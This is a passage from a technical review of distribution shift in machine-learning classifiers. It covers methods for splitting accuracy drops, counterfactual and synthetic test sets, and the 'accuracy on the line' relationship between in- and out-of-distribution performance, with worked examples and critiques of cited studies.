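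On the other CelebA tasks, the selector picked a suitable method 75% of the time, compared with 28.5% for random choice. Its error on the worst group was 47.7%, compared with 49.8% for the best single method and 44.9% for choosing the best method for each task. On MetaShift, a dataset of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, the selector reduced error from 40.1% to 39.0%. These gains were only one or two points. A selector that received only basic properties of each dataset still picked a suitable method 64.5% of the time on CelebA, so measurements of shift account for only part of the selector's success.

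A decision tree did nearly as well and gave readable rules. Its rules selected undersampling for severe shifts with enough data, adjusting the outputs when there was little data, and ERM or oversampling for mild shifts. Jiang and Teney tested only tasks with two classes and two attribute values, and had not yet tried real shifts such as those between hospitals. The four alternatives to ERM all change how much influence rare groups have, so the selector doesn't help when a value such as green is missing from training.

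### Splitting a drop in accuracy

A large shift between datasets may hardly affect a particular model, so it is also useful to measure how much each kind of shift reduces the model's accuracy. Cai and colleagues split the drop in accuracy into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to a changed relation between input and label. They measure the second part by comparing the model's error on the same inputs in both datasets, which is possible only for inputs that occur in both.

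An invented example shows why. Suppose a model classifies photographs taken in bright, dim or dark conditions.

| Light | Share of training data | Share of test data | Error in training conditions | Error in test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 60% | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Dim | 40% | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| Dark | 0% | 30% | Unknown | 50% |

The model's overall error is 18% on in-distribution data and 37% on the test data. Error on bright photographs rose by 10 points, but we can't say how much it rose on dark ones because the training data has no labeled dark photographs.

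Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution, C, that favours inputs common in both datasets. They give each input a probability proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), where p(x) and q(x) are its probabilities in the training and test data. Here the values are 0.18/0.9 = 0.2 for bright, 0.16/0.8 = 0.2 for dim and 0 for dark, so C is half bright and half dim. If P and Q are the training and test distributions, R_P(x) and R_Q(x) are the model's error rates on input x in each, and E is an average over the distribution named in its subscript, the rise in error is

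(E_C[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_C[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_C[R_Q])

The first term is 20% − 18% = 2 points, because hard but familiar inputs (the dim photographs) are more common in C than in the training data. The second is 30% − 20% = 10 points and comes from the changed relation between input and label. The third is 37% − 30% = 7 points and comes from inputs that are rare or absent in training. Reweighting the training data may help with the first, the second may require new labels or an additional variable, and the third usually requires new examples.

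The terms matched the shifts that Cai and colleagues had created in the census data. When education was missing, much of the drop between West Virginia and Maryland appeared in the second term. When the training data included nobody over 25, most of the drop appeared in the third term. The first term grew when the data included older people, but too few of them. The second term doesn't show which variable is missing, or whether new rules changed the labels, so someone still has to suggest a variable such as education and test it.

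The third term is also hard to interpret because it uses error rates from the test data only. The 50% error on dark photographs might reflect poor visibility, a change in the labels for those photographs, or both. The effects of an unseen factor value and an unmeasured variable can't be distinguished in a region with no training examples.

Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell the two datasets apart and use its estimated probabilities to weight the examples towards C. If the classifier separates the datasets almost perfectly, a few ambiguous examples can receive most of the weight, and the result may not apply to the rest. For images, Cai and colleagues compare features learned by a network, because the raw pixels of two photographs almost never match.

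Averages can also hide large changes. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 85% accuracy at one hospital and 83% at another, which could still have become much worse for one group of patients. The paper's method first tests whether performance has dropped in any sufficiently large group because the inputs, or their relation to the label, changed. If so, it tests whether a shift in only a few variables could explain the drop. It keeps a variable as a possible explanation unless the data rule it out, so a small dataset may leave several candidates for an expert to check.

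Other researchers try to divide the drop in performance between specific mechanisms. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) estimates how performance would change if, for example, the annotation protocol changed but the scanner stayed the same. Each change's contribution depends on the order in which the changes are made, so the method averages over orders. It could help with cases like the breast cancer study described earlier, whose new slides differed in both scanner and annotation protocol, but only if the assumed causal structure is right and reweighted training data can represent each change.

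### Scores that change with the features

Either approach can give different results for the same two datasets depending on which features are used. *Explore and Exploit the Diverse Knowledge in Model Zoo for Domain Generalization* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2023) measured diversity and correlation shift in the internal features of 35 pretrained models, using definitions close to those of OoD-Bench. On Terra Incognita, diversity shift ranged from 0.21 to 0.89 across the models. Some models' features also had substantial correlation shift, although OoD-Bench's estimate for the dataset was zero.

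Features from models pretrained without labels tended to have more diversity shift, perhaps because they preserve more detail about the source of an image. Those from models pretrained on more data tended to have less correlation shift. But a large shift in a model's features does not always mean poor accuracy. ResNet-152's features generally had more diversity shift than those of the smaller ResNet-50, yet ResNet-152 was more accurate on OOD data after fine-tuning.

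A method can also reduce one kind of shift while increasing another. DANN, which trains a network to make features from different datasets indistinguishable, scored below ERM on both groups in OoD-Bench. Cai and colleagues trained it on satellite images from before 2013 and tested it on images from 2016 onwards. Compared with ERM, DANN lost less accuracy to changed features, as intended, but more to a changed relation between features and label, and it was no more accurate on the later images. Measuring only how similar the features had become would have made DANN look like an improvement.

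The effect of a diversity shift depends on the model, even when researchers create the shift themselves. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) removed connected regions from tabular datasets, trained models on the remaining data and tested them on the removed regions. They compared LightGBM, which combines decision trees, with a model that adds up smooth curves. On one dataset, both had an R² of 0.99 on familiar data, but in the removed region the smooth model scored 0.90 and LightGBM scored −0.28.

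Across 22 datasets, the smooth model's scores fell significantly less than LightGBM's, but the comparison left out datasets on which both models scored below zero in the removed region. On two of these, the smooth model scored −111 and −232, while LightGBM scored between −5 and −6. A smooth curve can extend a pattern sensibly into a gap, but it can also be badly wrong there.

OoD-Bench's definitions also assume that the causal features are visible and keep the same relation to the label. This assumption fails when the label depends on something missing from the input. On the sorting line, for example, the standing order reverses 18.75% of the labels in the new plant. Shape is the only feature whose relation to the label has changed, so a perfect estimator would measure a correlation shift of 0.1875 and no diversity shift. A developer who took this as a sign of a spurious feature might try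 to stop the model from using shape, the only useful information in the photographs.

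## Synthetic test sets that change one factor at a time

Measures of shift compare datasets, so they can't show which features a particular model uses. A more direct test is to change only one factor in an image, such as colour, and see whether the model's answer changes. Two inputs that differ only in one deliberately changed factor are called a counterfactual pair. If the model answers them differently, the changed factor must be the reason.

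Suppose a developer takes the original test photographs from the running example, on which the classifier is 90% accurate, and makes two altered copies of each. One copy swaps red and blue, and the other dims the light. The three explanations for the drop to 75% now predict different results:

| Cause of the drop | Original photographs | Colours swapped | Light dimmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier uses colour | 90% | 10% | 90% |
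| Classifier fails in dim light | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Standing order reverses some labels | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The first row holds only if the classifier can still tell red from blue in dim light. In the last row, neither change matters, because the photographs never showed the order and the developer labels the altered copies by the usual rule. The developer would get the same result if the real cause were a visible factor that nobody had thought to alter.

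An effect in a controlled test also doesn't show how much the factor contributed to a real drop in accuracy. If 1% of the new photographs were dim, a 30-point loss in dim light would lower overall accuracy by only 0.3 points.

### Rendered, edited and annotated images

Rendering gives the most control over an image. *MAPS* (Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues, 2026) includes 2,618 three-dimensional models of objects from 560 ImageNet classes. Its software can render each object with any setting of nine factors: the camera's distance, roll and two viewing angles, the light's power and two angles, and the background's hue and saturation.

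They tested 20 networks trained on ImageNet, using objects from 100 classes and 5,000 images of each object. All nine factors varied at once but independently, so a regression could estimate the effect of each one with the others held fixed. The regression predicted the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. This difference is positive when the network classifies the image correctly.

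Camera distance had the largest average effect, and distance and elevation were among the three most important factors for every network. Some networks with similar accuracy had different weaknesses. For example, ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet differed markedly in sensitivity to background saturation and the power of the light.

Galella and colleagues suggest that ImageNet has too few photographs taken from such distances and elevations, which would make these rare or unseen factor values. But moving the camera away also shrinks the object and removes detail. They searched for settings in which each object was recognisable, and three reference networks all failed on five objects, mostly long ones such as a bullet train. One network recognised all five once the camera moved closer than the normal range allowed. Part of the effect of distance may therefore come from lost detail, which more training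 photographs could not restore.

Other test sets use edited photographs. ImageNet-E, for example, changes the background or the object's size, position or direction in photographs from 373 classes. The object stays realistic, but it's hard to edit a flat image to show the object from behind. Generative models can make more complicated changes, such as making an X-ray look as if it came from a different scanner, but they may also change things that should stay the same.

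Researchers can also leave the photographs unaltered and record how they differ. For *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023), trained annotators compared each of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set with three typical images of the same class and ticked which of 16 factors made it different, such as pose, texture, lighting or an object in the way. The annotators ticked pose and background for around 80% of images, so the researchers kept one main factor per image, the one closest in meaning to the annotator's written explanation.

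The researchers then divided a model's error rate on images with a given main factor by its overall error rate. For a Vision Transformer with 84% accuracy, this ratio was just over 2 for unusual textures, unusual subcategories (such as breeds) and partly hidden objects. Its error rate on those images was about a third, compared with 16% overall. The study covered 2,200 models, and these weaknesses were common across architectures and training methods.

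ImageNet-X compares different photographs, not altered copies of the same one, so a factor may be associated with errors without causing them. For example, photographs of dogs vary more than average in pose, so comparing photographs by pose partly compares dogs with other things. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also found that ImageNet's labels were less accurate for the factors on which the best models did worst, so some of the models' apparent errors may be correct answers.

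Pose was one of the least harmful factors in ImageNet-X, whereas camera elevation was one of the most harmful in MAPS. These findings are compatible because a photograph that is unusual mainly in its pose is otherwise typical of its class, and photographers rarely choose the extreme angles that a renderer can produce.

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also trained networks with different amounts of augmentation. Random changes to colour made the networks more robust to differences in colour and brightness, but raised the error ratio for pose. They interpret this as a harmful side effect, but the ratio can rise without any more errors on pose. For example, if overall error fell from 25% to 24% while error on unusual poses stayed at 20%, the ratio would rise from 0.80 to 0.83.

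### Finding faults from the variance of the loss

Sarkar proposes a procedure that both finds a model's faults and chooses new training data to repair them. First, a generator produces images in which the chosen factors vary independently. The developer runs the model on these images and records its loss, a measure of error, on each one. For each factor, a one-way analysis of variance then groups the images by that factor's value and calculates

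F = variance of the loss between groups / variance of the loss within groups

where both variances allow for the number of groups and images. If a factor has no effect on average, F should be close to 1.

The developer then classifies the faults. A factor is a coverage gap if performance falls at values that were rare or missing in training. A factor is a spurious dependency if it has a significant F value, should be irrelevant to the task, and isn't a coverage gap. The developer fills coverage gaps by generating images with the missing values. For spurious dependencies, the developer generates counterfactual pairs and penalises the network if its internal features differ within a pair.

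Sarkar tested this on the small model described earlier, which had two planted faults, a gap in orientations and a link between horizontal position and shape. The audit used 5,000 images in which all the factors varied freely.

| Factor | F before repair | F after repair | Planted fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape (the label) | 219.7 | 8.3 | None |
| Orientation | 45.9 | 20.3 | Missing values |
| Scale | 5.8 | 26.3 | None |
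| Horizontal position | 2.1 | 1.0 | Link to shape |
| Vertical position | 1.5 | 1.5 | None |

All five factors were significant before the repair. Sarkar classed orientation as a coverage gap and horizontal position as a spurious dependency, which matches the planted faults. Scale and vertical position were irrelevant to the task and fully covered in training, so the written rule would class them as spurious dependencies too, but Sarkar leaves them unclassified. A significant F value for scale may mean only that small shapes are harder to recognise.

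Training on 3,000 targeted images raised accuracy from 49.9% to 79.0%, or to 75.1% with the penalty. The same number of images drawn at random from the full range of factors gave 82.4%, and domain randomisation, which samples all the factors broadly, gave 85.1%. Sarkar treats the last two results as ideal reference points because their training images came from the same balanced distribution as the test set.

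However, a developer who can generate balanced images for the audit can also train on them. In this experiment, the audit helped explain the failure but was not needed to fix it. Targeting might be more useful when there are so many factors that uniform sampling would produce few images of each combination.

The second experiment used a network that labels every pixel in simple computer-generated scenes. Its 500 training scenes varied the material of the objects but kept five other factors fixed, including the background, the camera angle and the light. Background complexity had the highest F value, 89.8. The average overlap between predicted and true regions (where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.948 to 0.9995 with targeted training, to 0.998 with targeted training and the penalty, and to 1.000 with uniform sampling.

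Sarkar classed the background and the light's direction and intensity as spurious dependencies, and only occlusion as a coverage gap. But all of these factors had a single value in training, and a factor that never varies can't predict the label, so they are better described as cases of unseen factor values. The mistake matters little if the remedy for both is to add scenes in which the factor varies, but it means the experiment doesn't show that the audit can distinguish the two causes.

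After training with the penalty, the F value for camera angle rose from 2.2 to 134.5, and the value for light intensity from 10.3 to 97.6. Sarkar calls this sensitivity transfer, and suggests that when the penalty stops a network from using some cues, the network has spare capacity for others. This may be right, but F is a ratio, so it could also have risen because the other variation in the loss shrank.

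With 400 images and three camera angles, these F values mean that the share of the variance explained by camera angle rose from about 1% to about 40%. If the overall spread in the loss shrank more than sixfold, the camera's absolute effect still became smaller. A reduction that large is plausible, because the shortfall from perfect overlap fell from 0.052 to 0.002. Comparing the average loss at each angle before and after the repair would show whether the camera's absolute effect shrank.

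### A shortcut with no average effect

A one-way analysis can miss a shortcut completely. Take the classifier from Explanation 1, which uses only colour, and let the loss be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. A balanced test set contains equal numbers of the four possible objects:

| | Circle | Square | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Blue | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average loss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

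Average loss is the same for red and blue objects, and for circles and squares, so F is zero for both factors even though the classifier answers by colour alone. The shortcut appears only in the interaction between colour and shape. Changing a circle from red to blue raises the loss by 1, and the same change to a square lowers it by 1.

This is a serious problem for the audit, because a spurious feature normally helps with one label and hurts with another. The problem may explain why horizontal position had such a low F value in Sarkar's first experiment. With three shapes, a network that used only position would have been right on a third of the images at every position, and F would have been about 1. The actual network evidently made more errors at some positions than at others, and the audit could detect only this imbalance. If each of the 32 positions formed its own group, position explained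 only about 1.3% of the variance in the loss.

Sarkar acknowledges that some settings may need an analysis of several factors together. In the example above, analysing circles and squares separately would be enough. The regressions for MAPS avoid the problem similarly, because each covers a single object, whose label never changes. But averaging the slopes over objects can hide the effect again if some slopes are positive and others negative. A developer can also count how often the model's answer changes within counterfactual pairs. In the example, it would change in every pair, even though accuracy on the recoloured images would still be 50%.

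### Are eight images enough for five factors?

Testing every combination of five factors with two values each takes 2⁵ = 32 runs. Sarkar argues that eight runs are enough to estimate each factor's own effect without interference from interactions between pairs of factors. The suggested design tests all eight combinations of factors A, B and C, and uses their values to set the other two factors, D and E. If each factor's two values are coded as +1 and −1, D equals A × B and E equals A × C.

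Suppose A is colour, B is shape, C is size and D is light, with +1 meaning red, circle, large and bright. The light must then be bright for red circles and blue squares, and dim for red squares and blue circles. The table shows the loss for the classifier that uses only colour. Each row covers two runs, one with a large object and one with a small one.

| Colour (A) | Shape (B) | Light (D = A × B) | Loss |
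|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Circle | Bright | 0 |
| Red | Square | Dim | 1 |
| Blue | Circle | Dim | 1 |
| Blue | Square | Bright | 0 |

Every error occurs in dim light. A developer analysing these runs would conclude that light explains all the errors and that colour has no effect, even though the classifier uses only colour. The developer would then collect dim photographs, which would not remove the shortcut.

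Statisticians describe this kind of overlap by a design's resolution. In a Resolution III design, a factor's own effect can be mixed up with an interaction between two others. A Resolution IV design prevents this, but interactions can still be mixed up with one another. Sarkar labels the eight-run design Resolution IV, but *Tabulated Designs*, a catalogue from the US standards agency NIST, lists five factors in eight runs as Resolution III. According to documentation from SAS, a statistical software company, such designs offer no protection against interactions.

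A Resolution V design needs sixteen runs to estimate the effects of all five factors and all ten interactions between pairs, if interactions among three or more factors are negligible. Estimating those fifteen effects and the overall average uses all sixteen results and leaves none for measuring random variation, so the developer should render several objects at each setting. Sarkar's experiments do not test the eight-run design, because the audits used 5,000 and 400 images.

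### Simulating another scanner

Sarkar's experiments used only planted faults. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) compared altered medical images with real ones from another scanner or from patients of the other recorded sex, to test whether synthetic changes can predict how models perform on real data.

Their generator learns how an image's appearance depends on the scanner and, for chest X-rays, the patient's recorded sex. To alter an image, it first infers hidden variables that describe the rest of the image, such as the patient's anatomy. It then changes the scanner or sex and produces a new image from the same hidden variables. The model is causal in the sense that the researchers assume the scanner and sex affect the image but not each other.

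They trained classifiers to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from one scanner or one sex, then tested them on real images from the other. The real test images had the same proportions of pneumonia cases and age groups as the original test set. For mammograms, the task was to judge breast density, and they matched the proportions of the four density categories. Without this matching, a different mix of easy and hard cases could change performance even if the scanner had no effect.

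The generated test sets had the same number of images and mix of labels as the real ones. For comparison, the researchers also tried five simple perturbations of the original test images, such as blurring or changing the contrast. The table shows how closely the changes in performance on synthetic images followed those on real images.

| Change | Correlation, generated images | Correlation, best simple perturbation | Rank agreement, generated images |
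|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Recorded sex, chest X-rays | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Both, chest X-rays | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Scanner, mammograms | 0.69 | Lower | 0.53 |

The generated images also correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall in every comparison for chest X-ray scanners and in 96% of those for mammograms. They underestimated some of the drops on mammograms, especially for the 2000D scanner, where the average error in the predicted change was 0.031, hardly better than the 0.033 for the best simple perturbation.

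The correlation of 0.93 is less impressive than it looks because it comes from two groups of nine classifiers whose performance changed in opposite directions. Performance fell in the group moved to a Philips scanner and improved in the group moved to a scanner labelled IDC. A test that predicted only the direction of the change could produce a high correlation without identifying which classifier would do best on a given scanner.

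The rank agreement suggests that this happened. The measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs that both tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Of the 153 pairs of classifiers, 81 contain one from each group. A test that put all 81 in the right order and the rest in random order would have a τ of about 81/153 = 0.53. The actual value was 0.49, so there is no sign that the generated images could rank classifiers moving to the same scanner. For recorded sex, τ was 0.70, which is too high for direction alone to explain.

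The comparison with simple perturbations is also uneven. All the mammogram classifiers were trained on images from one scanner, so any fixed perturbation of the original test set, such as blurring, gives a classifier the same predicted drop for all three target scanners. Stammel and colleagues say they chose these perturbations to represent common stress tests, not as the best available predictors.

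The generator had the advantage of training on images from every scanner in the study, including the targets. It didn't use images of the test patients or any pneumonia or density labels. The method is therefore useful when a hospital has plenty of images from a new scanner but few expert labels for the task. The generator could not have simulated a scanner without any images from it.

Each classifier in the scanner tests was trained on images from a single scanner, so scanner type could not have predicted the label in training. The tests therefore measure performance on unseen factor values. Testing for a spurious link between scanner type and pneumonia would require training data in which pneumonia was more common on one scanner than another.

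### Searching for factors nobody listed

In the studies described so far, the researchers chose which factors to vary. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) introduces Detect, a tool that instead searches for factors that affect a model. Detect uses StyleGAN, an image generator with thousands of internal controls called channels. Many channels affect a recognisable property of the image, such as skin colour, lighting or eyebrow shape.

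Detect first generates an image and estimates how strongly each channel affects the classifier's output. It changes the most influential channels one at a time and keeps those that reduce the classifier's score for its answer by more than 40%. A vision-language model then compares the images before and after each change. For example, if the classifier is supposed to detect glasses and the change affected only the eyebrows, Detect labels the channel spurious.

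Chen and colleagues tested two classifiers that were both more than 99% accurate at detecting glasses. One was a ResNet-50 with all its layers trained on the task, and the other was a vision transformer called SWAG with only its final layers trained. For ResNet-50, 65% of the influential channels were relevant to glasses, compared with only 41% for SWAG. The irrelevant changes that affected ResNet-50 included eyebrow height and clothing, while SWAG responded more to lighting and face width.

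This is good evidence that two classifiers with nearly the same accuracy can respond to different things. The percentages are less certain, because Chen and colleagues counted only channels that were influential for more than one image. That excluded about a quarter of the cases for ResNet-50 and two-thirds for SWAG.

"Spurious" also has a weaker meaning here than elsewhere in the literature. An irrelevant channel counts as spurious if it changes the classifier's score, even if the answer stays right and the property it controls never predicted glasses in training. If brighter lighting lowers the score, the classifier may have learned a link between lighting and glasses, or it may have seen few faces in such bright light. Checking the training data for a correlation would help distinguish these explanations.

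Chen and colleagues also used the generated images to retrain the final layer of ResNet-50. Accuracy on other generated images near the boundary between the two answers rose from 93.5% to 100%, while accuracy on the original real test set stayed at 99.7%. The new training images and the harder test images came from the same generator, so the gain doesn't show that the classifier would do better on unusual real faces.

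Detect can find factors that nobody listed, but only if the generator can produce them. If all the faces used to train the generator were in daylight, for example, it may have no channel for street lighting at night. A missing factor is easier to overlook in a generator than in a renderer, where the developer has a complete list of the controls.

### Edits that change too much

A one-factor test can mislead if the generator is entangled, meaning that changing one factor also changes another. The channels that Detect uses scored 0.75 on a measure of how well they separate properties, compared with 0.54 for another set of controls in the same generator. When a change clearly affects glasses and slightly affects something else, Chen and colleagues count it as relevant and ignore the side effect.

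Sarkar built an entangled generator to test whether the audit could detect entanglement. Its images showed coloured shapes in three drawing styles, and the "rough" style also made the shape 30% larger. Compared with a generator without this fault, the F value for style rose from 2.4 to 7.1 and the F value for size fell from 11.4 to 3.6. Sarkar concludes that the audit can detect entanglement.

That conclusion depends on having the faultless generator for comparison. A developer with only the entangled one would see an F value of 7.1 and might wrongly conclude that the model relied on style. Even the comparison is hard to interpret, because the F value for shape fell by 4.1, nearly as much as the value for style rose, although shape was not entangled with anything.

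Afaq and Raza (2026), in *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, used several medical image editors to add or remove a finding, such as fluid around the lungs, in 2,400 cases. Three earlier editors made an unintended change in 7%, 8% and 9% of cases. The paper's new editor did so in 0.8% of cases, and in 1.7% of a sample of 240 that two readers judged without knowing which editor had produced the images.

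Unintended changes can matter even if they occur in only a few percent of counterfactual pairs. If a classifier changes its answer in 5% of pairs, and 7% of pairs contain an unintended change, then unintended changes could account for every changed answer. But if it changes its answer in 60% of pairs, most of the changed answers must have another cause, usually the intended change.

Afaq and Raza's editor limits unintended changes by restoring the original pixels outside the target region. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes a test that edits images with current editors, including FLUX.2 and Gemini Image, then measures how much of the changed area falls within the target object. Neither approach works for a change of scanner or lighting, which should affect the whole image.

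Even an edit that changes the right object can leave artefacts, such as blurred edges or unnatural textures. In 3.1% of cases in Afaq and Raza's test, the new editor made only the requested change but produced an image of unacceptable quality. A classifier might also respond to artefacts too faint for a person to notice. To check for this, a developer can run the original images through the editor without requesting a change. If accuracy falls on these copies too, the editor causes at least part of the apparent effect.

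## What accuracy across many models shows

Researchers can alter images to see what a single model responds to, but they can also compare many models on the same two unaltered test sets, one ID and one OOD. They plot each model as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis. If the points rise from left to right, models that do better on ID data also do better on OOD data, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. A downward trend means that higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy, as one would expect if the extra ID accuracy came from a harmful spurious feature.

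Accuracy in training and accuracy in testing were negatively related for two of the Colored MNIST networks described earlier. The ERM network given coloured digits was more accurate in training than the one given grey digits, but less accurate in testing. On real test sets, the relationship has mostly been positive.

### The line for ImageNet models

The best-known early plots come from 2020, when Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models included 78 standard ones, 86 that their developers had tried to make more robust, and 30 trained on far more data than ImageNet contains. Taori and colleagues stretched both axes near 0% and 100%, where accuracies bunch together, and fitted a straight line to the standard models only. The table gives r², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

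| Real test set | Content | r² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | A replication of the ImageNet test set | 1.00 |
| ObjectNet | Objects in varied positions and scenes | 0.95 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | Video frames, 30 broad classes | 0.95 |
| YTBB-Robust | Video frames, 24 broad classes | 0.83 |

A standard model's accuracy on ImageNet predicts its out-of-distribution accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Every standard model was still less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, so the fitted line lies below the diagonal on which the two accuracies would be equal. The fit is looser for YTBB-Robust, probably because its categories don't match ImageNet's well.

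This makes it easy to misread a gain in OOD accuracy. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that scores 80% on ID data and 75% on OOD data, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second has the higher OOD accuracy but loses 14 points between the test sets instead of 5. To separate robustness from general accuracy, they define the effective robustness of a model f as

ρ(f) = OOD accuracy of f − β(ID accuracy of f)

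where β(x) is the OOD accuracy that the fitted line predicts for a standard model with ID accuracy x. Suppose the line predicts 70% for a model with 80% ID accuracy and 80% for one with 90% (invented values). Then the first model has an effective robustness of 5 points and the second has −4.

A model can have high effective robustness and still be a bad choice. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images with tiny changes computed to fool it, gave an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test that scored each model on its worst frame from a short stretch of video. But it lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 models on those frames by an average of 8.5 points. The models' overall accuracy had fallen so much that the line predicted an even larger drop on the worst frames. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change a technique makes to a model's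 OOD accuracy.

Few techniques raised effective robustness on the four test sets in the table. Some models trained on more data did, but only by one or two points. The most accurate of these, which used 300 million extra images, reduced the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another model trained on the same 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. Models trained on as little as a thirty-second of ImageNet were less accurate on both test sets but stayed on the line.

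Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, credit Miller and colleagues with first showing in 2021 that ID and OOD accuracy are linearly related across many datasets and shifts. Miller and colleagues also gave the pattern its name. Their definition uses the probit function Φ⁻¹, which turns an accuracy into a position on the normal curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The models are on the line if, for some slope a and small tolerance ε, every model satisfies

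|Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) − a × Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy)| ≤ ε

If a is 1.25 and the fit is exact, a model with 84.1% ID accuracy has 78.8% OOD accuracy, and one with 97.7% has 94.5%. If a is negative, the line falls. The correlation between the two transformed accuracies measures how closely the points follow a line, not how steep the line is. Even when the correlation is near 1, large gains in ID accuracy can come with hardly any gain in OOD accuracy.

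Newer models fit this scheme less well, because it is often unclear what counts as OOD for a model trained on much of the web. In the CLIP experiments of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, one model would lie 23 percentage points above another in the plot only because its training set included sketches, paintings and other renditions. In Taori and colleagues' results, extra data likewise raised effective robustness by up to 29.1 points on ImageNet-R, which consists of renditions, but by only a point or two on photographs. High effective robustness may therefore mean only that the test set was not really OOD for that model.

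### Do synthetic corruptions predict real robustness?

Real test sets are expensive to collect, so developers often test models on photographs with added blur, noise or fog. Taori and colleagues checked whether models that withstood these corruptions unusually well also did unusually well on ImageNetV2. Among the non-standard models, the correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24. The correlation was −0.05 when they replaced the corruptions with tiny changes computed to fool the model.

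These low correlations don't rule out a synthetic test that works. Hardly any model had much effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so there was little variation to predict. Some individual corruptions, such as blur and changes in brightness, were better predictors than the average over all corruptions. But training a model on blurred or brightened images did not make it much more robust on the real test sets, so doing well on those corruptions may only be a sign of robustness that has other causes.

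In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) tried to choose corruptions more carefully. They measured how much training on one corruption made a network robust to another, and used the results to sort 40 corruptions into six categories, such as blurs, colour distortions and changes in lighting. They then drew thousands of random selections of corruptions and compared 21 models' performance on each selection with their performance on real test sets.

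Covering more categories of corruption helped a little. Six corruptions from two categories had an average correlation with robustness of 0.69 on ImageNetV2 and 0.64 on ImageNet-R. Taking one corruption from each of the six categories raised these to 0.75 and 0.68, and taking three from each raised them to 0.79 and 0.71. Two existing benchmarks did better than all three designs on ImageNetV2, at 0.86 and 0.92, but worse on ImageNet-R, at 0.57 and 0.44. The best choice of corruptions evidently depends on the real shift one wants to predict.

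All these correlations are far above the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found, largely, I suspect, because the two groups measured different things.

Laugros and colleagues used the raw drop in accuracy, without subtracting the drop that ID accuracy would predict. They describe their models' ID accuracies as comparable, but the models range from a small ResNet-18 to a very large network with extra pretraining data, and these two differ by more than 10 points on ImageNet. A more accurate model usually loses less accuracy on both corrupted and real images, which alone would produce a correlation between the two drops. The generated scanner images described earlier matched real changes more closely than simple corruptions did, but their generator had been trained on images from the target scanners.

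### What a rising line rules out

Many researchers have taken accuracy on the line as evidence that spurious features do little harm in practice. They argue that if models gained ID accuracy by exploiting such features, the models with the highest ID accuracy would do worst on OOD data, and the line would slope downward.

Suppose a classifier that uses only shape is 70% accurate on both ID and OOD data, and one that uses only colour is 90% accurate on ID data. The colour classifier's OOD accuracy is the share of OOD photographs in which colour still matches the label.

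| Colour agrees with the label in OOD data | Shape reader, ID and OOD | Colour reader, ID | Colour reader, OOD | Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 70% | 90% | 75% | Rises |
| 70% | 70% | 90% | 70% | Flat |
| 50% | 70% | 90% | 50% | Falls |

Models that use both colour and shape lie on the line between these two points. If a model follows colour in a random share m of photographs and shape in the rest, its ID accuracy is 70 + 20m and its OOD accuracy is 70 + (c − 70)m, where c is the percentage in the first column. The slope of the line is therefore (c − 70)/20, which is 0.25 in the first row and −1 in the last.

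The rising line in the first row correctly shows that the colour reader is the better of the two models, but it doesn't show how a better shape reader that nobody has trained yet would perform. If shape readers improved to 85%, the line for the same OOD photographs would slope downward, because the colour reader's 75% would then be the worse score.

The argument also assumes that the models differ in how much they use colour. Suppose instead that every model uses colour to classify half the photographs and shape to classify the rest, and that the models differ only in their accuracy when using shape, which ranges from 60% to 90%. If colour agrees with the label in half the OOD photographs, the weakest model scores 75% on ID data and 55% on OOD data, and the strongest scores 90% and 70%. Plotting OOD accuracy against ID accuracy gives a line with a slope of 1, even though using colour lowers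 the strongest model's OOD accuracy by 20 points, from the 90% it would reach using shape alone.

A fitted line describes differences between models, and a fault they all share can lower the whole line without changing its slope. Effective robustness has the same limitation. Its baseline comes from ordinary models, so a score of zero means only that a model is no worse than those models.

### Benchmarks that reward shortcuts

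*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a collection of seven datasets for testing models on new environments. They compared nine training methods and found that ERM, carefully implemented, did as well as the best of them on every dataset. This is weaker evidence against methods for avoiding spurious features than it seemed, because on some test sets a method that works as intended scores lower than ERM. In the first row of the table above, a method that removed all reliance on colour would score 70%, while ERM would score 75%.

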